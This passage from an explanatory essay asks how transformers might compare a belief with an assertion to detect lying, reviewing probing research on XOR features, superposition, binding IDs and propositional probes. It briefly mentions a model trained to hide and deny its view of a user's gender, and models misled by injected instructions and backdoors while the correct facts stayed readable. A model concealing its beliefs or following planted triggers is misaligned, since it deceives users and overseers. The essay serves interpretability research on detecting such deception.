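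r(x, y) = φ_q(x) · φ_k(y),

with several such products side by side if the relation has several aspects. Ordinary attention already computes these products, but it then multiplies them by values that describe the objects. The output is a mixture of how the objects compare and what they are. In the table above, the value b d produced exactly such a mixture.

The Abstractor replaces the values with symbols, which are vectors that identify an object without describing it. A symbol can stand for an object's position in the sequence, for instance. With S for the list of symbols, the module computes

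σ( φ_q(X) φ_k(X)ᵀ ) S,

where X is the list of objects and σ is an activation function. The output can depend on the objects only through their relations, unless the designer lets the choice of symbol depend on the objects as well. The function σ can be softmax, but Altabaa and colleagues also allow functions that treat each score separately, such as tanh or no function at all, since competition between positions can hide a relation that matters. With no function and a single symbol d, the comparison of belief and assertion would come out as bs times d, a mismatch direction ready to read.

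Experiments with the Abstractor suggest that its design makes comparison easier to learn. In one, researchers put 64 random vectors in an arbitrary order and trained networks on half of the 4,096 possible pairs to tell which vector comes first. An Abstractor learned to judge pairs it had never seen. An MLP didn't learn the task, although MLPs can represent comparisons. A relational network that encoded both objects in the same way also failed, because its inner product is the same in either order. Similarly, a head that encodes a belief and an assertion in the same way could detect that they differ, but not that the assertion is stronger than the belief supports.

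Altabaa and colleagues argue that standard transformers need more data to learn relations, because nothing in the architecture keeps the relation separate from the objects. So a language model could well contain the comparison bs in its attention scores without having a clean direction for it in the residual stream.

### Comparison by rescaling

Transformers regularly rescale their activation vectors to a standard length, which keeps the numbers from growing out of control. In its simplest form, this normalisation divides a vector by its length:

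N(v) = v / ‖v‖.

The rescaling step in layer normalisation is not linear, because it divides each entry by a length that depends on all the entries. Take the vector (b − s, 1), whose second entry is constant. On a match, the vector is (0, 1), which has length 1, so rescaling leaves it unchanged. On a mismatch, it is (1, 1) or (−1, 1), which has length 1.41, so the second entry shrinks to 0.71. A linear probe can then read m from the second entry, which was the same for all four combinations of b and s before rescaling. *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (2024) shows more generally that a network can solve the XOR problem using only linear maps and layer normalisation.

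Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, found a tiny transformer that learns this method by itself. It is trained to predict the next token in sequences of four tokens, x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are their attributes, for example "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". Each subject has one correct attribute g(x). In most sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. If the model detects that "France, Rome" is wrong, it can better predict the next subject's attribute by not relying on its memory.

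The researchers justify this design by observing that falsehoods cluster in real text. In a collection of news articles, annotators marked about 2% of the events mentioned as certainly not having happened. Two events from the same article both had this mark about twice as often as expected by chance.

The model has one attention layer with a single head, a normalisation step and no MLP. Through training, its value matrix comes to do two things. A subject adds its stored attribute and subtracts itself. An attribute adds the subject it belongs to and subtracts itself. For "France, Paris" the sum is

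(Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0,

and for "France, Rome" it is

(Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome),

where nothing cancels. The stored attribute, Paris, plays the part of the belief, and the observed attribute, Rome, plays the part of the assertion.

At this stage a linear probe still can't separate true pairs from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues prove this using the parallelogram argument again. Without normalisation, the output is the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the attribute. The outputs for the two true pairs, "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome", therefore add up to the same total as the outputs for the two false pairs, "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris".

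Normalisation changes this because false pairs produce longer vectors. Suppose the four terms left over in a false pair each have size 1, and every vector also contains two terms that always have size 1, one for the current token and one for its position. The squared length is then 2 for a true pair and 2 + 4 = 6 for a false one. Dividing by the length makes the position term 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for true pairs and 1/√6 ≈ 0.41 for false ones. The position term's direction therefore encodes the mismatch between the stored and observed attributes.

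The tiny model also uses the result when it predicts the next token. Because true pairs give shorter vectors, dividing by the length enlarges the scores from which the model picks that token, so it predicts the second attribute more confidently after a true pair than after a false one. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained every part of such a model, including its token vectors, it memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but the truth direction appeared only after about 7,500. Linear probes succeeded after the normalisation step, but before it they did no better than always guessing the more common answer.

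It is less clear that large models work this way. In Llama 3 8B, a linear classifier separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. The model was about 4.5 times less likely to complete a statement correctly after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the truth direction to the activations at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. These results match the theory's predictions about behaviour but don't test the mechanism. Ravfogel and colleagues examined the mechanism in another model, Pythia 6.9B, and found no evidence that normalisation itself separates true from false. The signal became readable gradually, over many layers.

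In the tiny model, the mismatch triples the squared length of the vector. It may have a much smaller effect in a large model, where the same vector holds a great deal of other information. If the rest has a squared length of 100, a mismatch that adds 1 shrinks the constant entry by only about half a per cent. The tiny model also normalises the residual stream itself, whereas models such as Llama and Qwen normalise the copy that each block reads, so a block would still have to write the rescaled entry back. Ravfogel and colleagues present the mechanism as one way a truth direction can arise, and probably not the only one.

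### What has to come first

A transformer runs its layers in a fixed order, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed at the same or earlier positions. Both the belief and the assertion must therefore be available before the layer that compares them.

A model with 24 layers might finish computing its belief about the pharmacy in layer 15, at the word "pharmacy", and its choice of reply in layer 20, at the last position before the answer. Layer 21 is then the earliest layer that can compare them, which leaves three layers to act on the result. If the model computes its choice of reply only in the last layer, no layer is left at that position to compare it with the belief.

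Even at layer 21, the model compares its belief with a planned output. A language model's last layer gives each possible next token a probability, and a separate procedure usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the model believes the pharmacy is open and gives "open" a probability of 0.7 and "closed" 0.3. Whether it contradicts its belief depends on a draw that happens after every layer has run, so the network can represent at most how likely a mismatch is.

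The model can compare the belief and the assertion more easily after it has output the answer. The chosen word becomes part of the input for the next position, so the assertion is available there from the start. The belief is available at its earlier position after layer 15, so layer 16 can compare the two, leaving eight more layers to use the result. This is too late to change the word, but a model could still correct itself in the next sentence.

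The toy transformers show the same ordering on a small scale. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained models with three layers, four out of five learned to check the first pair at its attribute y, the earliest position where both halves of the statement are present. The next layer then copied the verdict to x′, where the model needs it. With only one layer there is no time for copying, and the model makes the comparison at x′ directly. In a one-layer model, a probe for truth had an AUC of 0.91 at x′ but only 0.57 at y. (The AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing.)

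Measurements on pretrained models also fit a comparison made at one position whose result is then moved to another. Vicidomini read the activations of 14 small language models at the full stop after true and false sentences. The full stop is always the same token, so any difference must have come from earlier positions. Truth was most readable part of the way through each network, for example after 10 of 28 layers in one and 20 of 32 in another. At that layer, what attention had added separated true from false better than what the MLP had added in all 14 models, although in four the gap was smaller than the margin Vicidomini counts as real. These measurements don't show whether attention made the comparison or only delivered the result of an earlier MLP.

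For facts from training, the belief may be stored in the weights of the layer that compares it with the statement. That layer then needs only the subject and the statement as inputs, and a probe for the belief may find nothing in earlier layers. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues found that attention heads seemed to check directly whether "banana" and "yellow" go together. They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then match it with the stated colour, but they found no clear sign of this. In the toy transformer, likewise, a single layer looks up the stored attribute and compares it with the observed one. But if the model learned during the conversation that the pharmacy is closed, that belief exists only in the activations, and some head has to fetch it.

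Written reasoning relaxes the constraint on the assertion. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to hide its view of the user's gender. By the time the model produced its denial, its belief and its plan were both already written in its input, so they were available to every layer, including the first.

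## Do networks encode such combinations even when they have no use for them?

If a linear probe can read the mismatch m on balanced data, the activations depend jointly on the belief b and the assertion s. Experiments from January 2024 weaken the case that the model therefore has some use for the comparison, such as keeping track of its own lies. In those experiments, probes could read the XOR of two features that a language model has no obvious use for combining.

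### Alice, Bob and the word "not"

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested that language models may have a direction for the XOR of two features even where they have no obvious use for it. Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher, found this absurd and ran the experiments to refute it.

Marks used LLaMA-2-13B and 3,000 short statements about cities, half of them containing "not". He put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. A typical input was "Alice: The city of Turin is not in Italy." Each input had three yes-or-no properties: whether it began with "Alice", contained "not", and was true. Marks trained linear probes on the layer 14 residual stream at the final full stop, using 80% of the statements, and tested them on the rest.

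"Begins with Alice XOR contains not" is a useless property. It holds for "Alice: The city of Bangkok is in Thailand" and for "Bob: The city of Shanghai is not in Mexico", which have nothing interesting in common, but a linear probe detected it almost perfectly. Marks got similar results when he moved the names to the end of the statements, and when he used random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". He also took the activation of each negated statement and subtracted the average for negated statements, then did the same for the other statements using their own average. No linear probe can detect "not" well after this change, but probes could still detect its XOR with "Alice". Marks conceded that Shah had been right.

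To check whether any network of this size would do the same, Marks shuffled the weights within each of the model's matrices. This destroys what the model learned in training but keeps many of the weights' statistical properties. Probes on the shuffled network could still detect "Alice" and "not", since each token still has its own fixed vector. They did not exceed 75% accuracy on the XOR, which a probe can reach using the two features separately. So the probes' ability to read the XOR in the original model apparently depends on something that training produces.

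Other attempts to find XORs were less successful. One researcher put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of 100,000 Amazon product reviews and trained probes on a different model's activations. The probes identified the name and the review's sentiment with over 90% accuracy, but the XOR of the two with at most 75%. The researcher had low confidence in this result. In Pythia-70m, a far smaller model, another group's XOR probes exceeded 75% accuracy only in the last layer at one stage of training. Reviews are longer and more varied than statements about cities, which may explain part of the difference. The evidence falls well short of showing that a language model has a direction for the XOR of any two features it represents.

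### Where the extra direction could come from

The XOR might be useful. Shah pointed out that "not" reverses the meaning of so much text that a model might learn to combine it with everything, even if only a few of the results matter. More generally, the early layers run before the model has determined what the text requires, so it may be useful for them to compute many combinations that later layers can select from. This explanation is more plausible for "Alice" and "not" than for "true" and "banana".

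Interference is another possible cause. Suppose two attention heads carry the information that the statement begins with "Alice", and they write u₁ and u₂. If "not" is present, the second head gives it some of its attention and writes only 0.9 u₂. With v for the direction of "not", the four cases are

neither: 0

"Alice" only: u₁ + u₂

"not" only: v

both: u₁ + 0.9 u₂ + v.

The two cases where XOR is false now add up to u₁ + 0.9 u₂ + v, and the two where it is true add up to u₁ + u₂ + v. The difference, 0.1 u₂, breaks the parallelogram. If u₁ and u₂ point in different directions, the four points no longer lie in one plane, and a probe can read the XOR as long as the noise is small enough. No part of the network has set out to compute it. (If "not" merely weakened the whole "Alice" signal by a tenth, the points would stay in a plane and the XOR would remain unreadable.)

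Marks leaned towards a third explanation, in which the probe adds up many weak clues. A model might well have a feature for "first name Michael and last name Jordan", because the combination identifies a person. It is unlikely to have one for "Alice and not", but hundreds of its other features may be slightly more common when both are present. Suppose 100 such features each separate the two XOR classes by half a standard deviation, with independent noise. Their sum separates the classes by five standard deviations, so a threshold halfway between them classifies 99.4% of examples correctly. Marks still found the near-perfect accuracy surprising, because it is unclear why so many features would correlate with a meaningless combination.

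These explanations can all be partly true. The shuffled network is evidence against the idea that any large network produces XORs by chance, but not against interference or weak clues, which depend on the many useful computations a trained model performs. Another researcher's quick experiment with random MLPs supports the same conclusion. Probes could read XORs from these networks only when the input contained many copies of each feature, and trained language models may well have such redundancy.

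### Computing every pair at once

A theoretical result suggests that networks can compute these combinations with few neurons. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, which works if only a few features are active at a time. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, ask whether a network can also compute new features this way. Their test case is the "universal AND". Given N yes-or-no features, with at most k of them on at once, one MLP layer has to make the AND of every pair readable by a weighted sum, with error below ε.

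The obvious way to compute the AND of every pair of features uses one neuron per pair, or about 500,000 neurons for 1,000 features. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random set of features and make it active when at least two of them are on. With N features and D neurons, each connection exists with probability log²N / √D. Any two features therefore share about log⁴N neurons, and the average activity of these neurons gives the AND of the two features. Other active features can disturb this average, but any three features share only about log⁶N / √D neurons. As the layer gets wider, this becomes a small fraction of the neurons that the pair shares, so the average barely changes.

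The required width depends on how the features arrive:

| Inputs to the layer | Sufficient width, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|
| One input per feature | log⁸N / ε² |
| Features already in superposition | √N / ε², times powers of log N |

The second row comes from the theorem in the body of the paper. The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, N^(2/3), which otherwise appears in a theorem about deep networks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also report √N for the single layer in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, and they warn against treating these formulas as practical estimates. For a million features, log⁸N is about 25 billion. With ε = 0.1 and a constant factor of 1, the first formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, while one neuron per pair would take only 500 billion. The formulas do save neurons for large enough N, but they are little help in estimating the size of an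 actual model.

More relevant to probing is another theorem by Hänni and colleagues, which states that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights also makes every pairwise AND readable. Four neurons with weights of +1 or −1 on the belief and the assertion are enough to see why:

| Weight on b | Weight on s | Only b on | Only s on | Both on | Neither on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
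| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The total activity of the neurons whose two weights have the same sign, minus the total for the others, is 2 when both features are on and 0 otherwise, which is twice the AND. The last two rows, the comparison neurons ReLU(b − s) and ReLU(s − b), add up to the XOR on their own. In a random layer, about half of all neurons have weights with opposite signs for any given pair of features, so a layer can contain the comparison of belief and assertion without having been trained to. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain Marks's results.

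The shuffled network's weights were also random, yet its XOR was not readable. This doesn't necessarily contradict the theorem, which concerns a single wide layer with sparse inputs and a readout constructed from the weights. Marks's probe had to find the signal from 2,400 examples, after 14 shuffled layers had mixed it with everything else in the statement. Shi and colleagues note that the constructions don't guarantee that a probe trained on limited data will succeed. So the theorem makes accidental XORs plausible, but it doesn't show that randomness produced the ones in LLaMA.

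### From AND to XOR, and beyond two features

A probe that can read two features, b and s, and their AND can also read their XOR, which equals b + s − 2(b AND s), but the errors add up. If each of the three readouts is off by at most ε, the XOR can be off by as much as 4ε, so a threshold of ½ is guaranteed to classify it correctly only when ε is below 1/8. For the AND alone, the same threshold works whenever ε is below ½.

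Hänni and colleagues extend the method to ANDs of more features, and so to any small logical function. But the XOR of n features is a weighted sum of all their ANDs, and the absolute values of the weights add up to (3ⁿ − 1)/2. That total is 4 for two features, 13 for three and 121 for five, so the readouts must be far more accurate with each added feature.

This helps with one of Marks's worries, that N features have about 2^N possible XORs, too many for any model to track. Shah proposed that accidental XORs fade as they involve more features, and the growing weights are one reason to expect this. A theorem by Jürgen Forster also implies a hard limit. If every combination of n features can occur, linear probes need a space of roughly 2^(n/2) dimensions to read all their XORs. The residual stream of LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, enough for at most 24 features. The model surely represents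 more than that, so it can't linearly represent every XOR. There are far fewer XORs of pairs, and a mismatch between belief and assertion is one of them.

Toy experiments show that training can produce such layers too. The network in *Compressed Computation* has 100 inputs, three of them on at a time, and learns to output the AND of every pair through 1,000 neurons. After training, each neuron's input weights take one of two values, roughly 0.1 and −0.25, and every neuron contributes to every output. For any pair of inputs, let P be the average activity of the neurons with a positive weight on the first input and a negative weight on the second, Q the average for those with the reverse, and R the average for those with negative weights on both. Ignoring the other inputs, P + Q − 2R is 0.15 when exactly one of the pair is on and 0 otherwise, so a linear probe could read the pair's XOR even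 though the network was trained only on AND. With ten or more inputs on at a time, training began to favour other solutions, including one that adds the two inputs and so leaves a linear probe no way to read the XOR.

Whether training produces shared circuits seems to depend on the task and the loss function. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute about a 50-neuron network trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. Braun and colleagues (2025) reported that it did better than a network that computes the ReLU perfectly for 50 features and ignores the rest, and concluded that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that this advantage disappeared once they removed an unintended linear mixing of the features from the task. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the corrected task. With squared error, the network handled half the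 features and dropped the others, but with a loss that penalised large errors more heavily, it spread each feature over five to seven shared neurons.

### When the belief is only weakly represented

All these constructions need features whose readouts stay close to 0 or 1. Many probes meet only a weaker standard, in which some threshold separates the yes cases from the no cases, however narrowly. Hänni and colleagues show why this can be insufficient, using two features that are "on" when the coordinates x and y, each between −1 and 1, are positive. A layer's output can change only so fast as its input changes, say by at most 10 per unit of input. With y clearly positive, the AND should be 1 at x = 0.01 and 0 at x = −0.01, but the layer's outputs at those two points can differ by at most 0.2. No MLP layer of any width can keep the two cases a fixed distance apart for all inputs.

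The paper's theorem goes further and states that no layer makes the AND linearly separable. That is too strong for this example, because a layer can compute the smaller of x and y as y − ReLU(y − x), which is positive exactly when both x and y are. The argument rules out only separation with a margin, and the same reasoning applies to XOR. A model may hold many beliefs with little confidence, so that their activations lie close to the boundary between "open" and "closed". A belief probe might still classify most of them correctly, but any mismatch signal the network computes from them would be faint, and later layers might be unable to use it reliably.

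### Why probes don't fail all the time

Marks had another reason to doubt that models represent arbitrary XORs. If they did, he argued, linear probes should hardly ever work on new kinds of data. Write belief and assertion as +1 or −1, and suppose their product has its own direction z:

h = h₀ + b u + s v + bs z,

where u, v and z are perpendicular. Now train a belief probe only on conversations in which the model answers "open", so that s is always +1. The activations are then h₀ + v + b(u + z). Since u and z always appear together, the probe learns the direction u + z. When the model answers "closed", s is −1, the activations are h₀ − v + b(u − z), and the part of the probe's score that depends on belief is

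(u + z) · b(u − z) = b (‖u‖² − ‖z‖²).

If u and z have the same length, this is zero, so the score no longer depends on the belief and the probe's accuracy falls to 50%.

The constant feature could be the user's name, the subject or the language instead of the assertion, so the training data would have to vary all of them. But linear probes often do transfer. In Marks's own experiment, a truth probe trained only on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's.

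Shah replied that basic features, such as "Alice" and "not", are more salient than their combinations, meaning that activations vary more along the basic features' directions. The formula above shows how much this helps. Suppose the probe scores 99% in training and the noise is normally distributed and equally strong in every direction.

| Length of z compared with u | Accuracy after s changes |
|---|---|
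| 0.25 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 92% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 19% |

An XOR direction half as long as the basic one lowers the probe's accuracy by only seven percentage points. Marks's data are consistent with this. When he ranked directions by how much the activations varied along them, "not" appeared on the first and "Alice" on the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards. Shah thought this unsurprising whatever the origin of the XOR, since accidental combinations should be faint and a model should devote less capacity to less useful ones.

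Salience gives no protection when the constant feature is honesty. Suppose a researcher trains a belief probe only on honest replies, so that s always equals b. The activations are then h₀ + z + b(u + v), and the probe learns u + v, a mixture of belief and assertion. When the model lies, the probe's score becomes b(‖u‖² − ‖v‖²). Assertion is also a basic feature, and near the answer v may well be longer than u. The score would then have the wrong sign whenever the model lies, even if the network has no mismatch direction.

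### Negation, a combination that models need

The truth of a statement that may contain "not" is also an XOR, combining whether "not" is present with whether the statement would be true without it. Unlike "Alice XOR not", it affects what text is likely to come next, so training rewards a model for computing it.

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger and colleagues describe the result as a two-dimensional truth subspace, which they found in models from several families. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Their model of the activations is

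h = μ + t g + tp q,

where μ is an average for statements of the same kind. The direction g encodes whether the statement is true. The direction q encodes tp, which for the city statements is +1 whenever the city really is in the named country, with or without "not". Marks's probes could read this property as well, as the XOR of truth and "not", but unlike "Alice XOR not" it has an obvious meaning.

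The calculation for the belief probe also applies here. A truth probe trained only on affirmative statements learns g + q, and its score on negated statements is t(‖g‖² − ‖q‖²). If q is longer than g, the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true. This would explain why such probes fail in early layers, where q is stronger. By the middle layers g is stronger, so a combination that the model needs can become at least as large as a basic feature. By contrast, "Alice XOR not" stayed small in the one layer that Marks examined.

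### Judging a decodable mismatch

Suppose a probe reads m with 99% accuracy on a four-cell dataset. The network has then combined belief and assertion somewhere, but it may also have combined belief with an irrelevant feature, such as "the user is called Alice". Researchers can check this by training probes for several meaningless XORs on the same activations, with the same number of examples. If those probes work equally well, the 99% gives no reason to think that the model treats lying as special. It would be more interesting if m stood out, for example if activations varied far more along its direction than along those of the meaningless XORs, as they do for truth under negation.

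Even that would not prove the model uses m. Hänni and colleagues caution that a successful probe may be weak evidence of use even when its direction explains, say, 80% of the variance.

A failed linear probe doesn't prove that a signal is absent, either. Shi and colleagues describe two rarely active features that share a single axis, one pushing the activation up and the other pushing it down. However rare the features are, the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each. A readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, because they are hardly ever active at the same time. A linear probe would detect a mismatch signal stored this way only weakly, although the next MLP layer could read it easily.

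## How does a model match a statement with the right belief?

A real conversation involves many propositions and more than one person, so to detect its own lies, a model would have to compare each assertion with the right belief. That belief must be about the same proposition, it must be the model's own rather than the user's, and the model must have held it when it made the assertion. For example, if the model truthfully says that the pharmacy is open but compares this with its belief that the bakery is closed, it will mistake the statement for a lie.

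### Two situations with the same sum

Imagine a network that represents a situation by adding up one vector for each thing and each property in it. If the pharmacy is open and the bakery is closed, the total is

pharmacy + open + bakery + closed.

If the pharmacy is closed and the bakery is open, the total is

pharmacy + closed + bakery + open,

which is the same vector. The statement "the pharmacy is open" agrees with the belief in the first situation and contradicts it in the second, so the mismatch m differs between them. This is worse than the XOR problem, which a non-linear classifier can solve. Here the two situations are one point, so no classifier can tell them apart. The same thing happens with people: "model + open + Alice + closed" leaves it unclear whether the model or Alice takes the pharmacy to be open.

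Psychologists and neuroscientists call this the binding problem. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure in bits how far a network has solved it. Let F list the features present in a scene, O the objects (each a combination of features), and Z the network's activations. The binding information in Z, over and above the features, is

I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z),

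where I(O; Z) is the number of bits that Z provides about O. If the pharmacy and bakery situations are equally likely, F is the same in both and O has one bit of uncertainty. The plain sum provides none of that bit.

Huang and colleagues applied the measure to vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches and keep one summary vector for the whole image. The patch vectors together contained nearly all of the binding information, which specifies which features belong together. The summary vector contained less than half, and most of that was in a quadratic form, which a classifier can use only by multiplying entries together. So a network can encode binding even when a linear probe on any single vector detects little of it.

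### Roles and fillers

A network could avoid the ambiguity by giving "pharmacy open" and "bakery open" unrelated directions. But a conversation can introduce new propositions, and the network can't have learned a direction for each one in advance.

Tensor product representations, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, build these directions from reusable parts. Each role, such as "the pharmacy's status", has a vector r, and each filler, such as "open", has a vector f. To bind them, the network multiplies every entry of r by every entry of f. The result is a table of numbers called the outer product, r fᵀ. A whole situation is the sum of these tables:

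B = r₁ f₁ᵀ + r₂ f₂ᵀ + …

Let the pharmacy's role be (1, 0) and the bakery's (0, 1), and let "open" be (1, 0) and "closed" (0, 1). The two situations now differ:

| Situation | First row of B | Second row of B |
|---|---|---|
| pharmacy open, bakery closed | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| pharmacy closed, bakery open | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

Multiplying B by the pharmacy's role vector r, a step called unbinding, looks up the pharmacy's status. The product rᵀB is the first row of B, which is "open" in one situation and "closed" in the other. If the role vectors overlap, the product also includes some of the bakery's status. With role vectors of length 1 and an overlap of 0.6, the first situation gives "open" plus 0.6 times "closed", which is still closer to "open".

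The score for whether role r has filler f is

rᵀ B f = sum over i and j of r_i f_j B_ij.

For a fixed role and filler, the numbers r_i f_j are fixed weights on the entries of B, so a linear probe can compute the score. A probe for "the pharmacy is open" can work perfectly on a network that stores its beliefs this way, but only for that proposition. If the relevant proposition changes from one input to the next, r must come from the input too, and the score multiplies one part of the activations by another. A researcher can train a separate probe for every proposition, but then the researcher chooses which belief to compare.

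Binding also doesn't solve the XOR problem. Even if B has one role for the model's belief about the pharmacy and another for its assertion, the network must still combine b and s non-linearly to get m. It must then bind m to the statement it describes, because if a reply contains one honest statement and one lie, "pharmacy + match + bakery + mismatch" doesn't show which statement is the lie.

### Squares and colours in the Othello network

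In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) looked for this kind of structure in the network trained on Othello games, where the roles are the 64 squares and the fillers are "mine", "yours" and "empty". They trained a probe that learns one vector r per square, one vector f per filler, and a linear map from the activations to B. The probe scores each combination of square and filler by rᵀ B f. Ordinary linear probes instead use 192 separate directions, one for each combination.

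This probe matched the linear probes' 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. To test whether the 192 directions were simply redundant, the researchers also compressed them with a standard method to about the same number of parameters, which reduced accuracy to 85%. The learned square vectors also reflected the board's layout. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a given square's vector belonged to squares next to it, far more than for control probes fitted to random codes. When the researchers replaced one filler in B and mapped the change back into the activations, the network's predicted moves matched the altered board with almost no errors.

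Multiplying out the parts of the probe nearly recovers the original 192 directions. A direction for "the pharmacy is open" might likewise be part of a larger structure that also covers bakeries and museums. Lee and colleagues claim only that the Othello network's linear directions can be factored this way, not that the network computes tensor products. Their method also requires the researcher to know the roles beforehand, and a conversation has no fixed list of propositions the way an Othello board has 64 fixed squares.

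### Matching labels

For facts stated in a prompt, language models seem to use a simpler method that relies on addition. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models prompts which stated that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asked for one person's city. They argue that the model adds an abstract label, a binding ID, to each name and each country, and that names and countries that belong together get corresponding labels:

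"Alice" = f(Alice) + name label 0, "France" = f(France) + country label 0

"Bob" = f(Bob) + name label 1, "Thailand" = f(Thailand) + country label 1.

To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose label corresponds to his. Addition is enough here because each word has its own position. If the network added all four vectors into one, the binding would be lost again, because swapping the two country labels would not change the total.

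In LLaMA-30b, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the labels by averaging over 500 samples. They then added it to one country's activations and subtracted it from the other's. If the model uses the labels to match names with countries, it should place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. They did the same with the names alone, and then with names and countries together. Changing both should restore the original pairs. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original prompt.

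| Labels swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. This is strong evidence because the intervention changes which facts go together without changing the facts. The intervention also suggests a way to change whether beliefs and assertions match without changing either. For example, a model might believe that the pharmacy is open and the bakery is closed, and say so. If matching labels connect its beliefs to its assertions, swapping the labels on the two beliefs should turn both honest statements into mismatches. The experiments with Alice and Bob didn't test this, because the model made no assertions that could conflict with a belief.

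The labels partly carry over between tasks. With three people, where guessing gives about 33% accuracy, label differences estimated from the same task gave 88%, and those estimated from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, but also found a question-answering task on which the model used a different method.

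All of this concerns facts that the model reads in its prompt. The model doesn't need a label to look up a fact stored in its weights, but it might need one afterwards to connect the retrieved belief with the statement it is making.

### Reading whole propositions

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) describes propositional probes, which use the labels to read complete propositions, such as "Alice lives in Laos", from a model's activations. First, linear probes check the activations at each word for a name, a country, an occupation or a food. Then a similarity score compares the labels on each attribute with those on each name, and the attribute goes to the name with the highest score. Because the score takes two activations as input, it can detect a match that a linear probe on either one would miss.

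Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences about two people, using layer 20 of 40 in Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2. They tested the probes on short stories and on Spanish translations of those stories. They scored the results with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of propositions in both the decoded list and the true list by the number in either. The probes scored within 10% of what the researchers got by asking the model directly.

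Three of the tests made the model answer wrongly. One used a prompt containing an injected instruction, another used a model with a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off), and the third used occupations that invite gender stereotypes. In all three, the decoded propositions were more faithful to the prompt than the model's answers were.

So the correct fact can remain in the activations, attached to the correct person, while the output contradicts it. A researcher studying honesty can treat that fact as the belief b and compare it with the assertion s. The fact's presence in the activations doesn't show that the network compares them. It also doesn't show that the model believes the decoded propositions, since a model can keep track of what a story says without taking it to be true.

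### Order, names or cells?

Researchers disagree about what the labels are. Feng and Steinhardt gradually exchanged the position codes of the two names, and then of the two countries, and the model's answers hardly changed. They concluded that binding doesn't depend on position. Later work attributed binding to order, with the model encoding that Bob is in the second pair and retrieving the second country. These claims are compatible because a label can encode "second pair" without encoding exactly where that pair appears in the text.

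Order turns out to be unreliable in long lists, however. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, separated three methods of retrieval with an ingenious pair of prompts:

| Pair | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

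They patched the activations at the last word of the second prompt into the first prompt. The model should then answer "jam" if these activations encode "second pair", "ale" if they encode the name "Ann", and "pie" if they contain a direct pointer to the word "pie".

With 20 groups in the list, the model relied almost entirely on order at the beginning and end. In the middle, order accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the model relied more on names and pointers. Many of its other answers came from groups close to the one it would have chosen by order alone. For one model, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula that combines all three methods. Its predicted answer probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, where 1 means identical. Order alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating every group as equally likely. They found the same broad pattern in nine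 models.

If a model matched its assertions with its beliefs by order, it would sometimes compare its tenth claim with its belief about the ninth or eleventh. This mistake could hide a lie or produce a false alarm. The risk may grow as the conversation gets longer. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, information about order almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

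One label per person is also not enough when the same person has several attributes, such as a birthplace and a current home. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* that the activations at an attribute encode two numbers, one for the entity and one for the relation. Each number varies along its own direction, so the combinations form a grid. "Berlin" might be in the cell for the second person and the second relation. In Llama 3 8B, two to five dimensions of layer 15 were enough to read both numbers accurately. When the researchers moved the activations for "Berlin" around the grid, the model gave "Berlin" the highest score only when they were in the right cell. Disturbing the grid reduced the model's accuracy, while disturbing random directions had little effect. On the gender-stereotype test from the work on propositional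 probes, the grid identified the right person about 95% of the time, better than the original probes.

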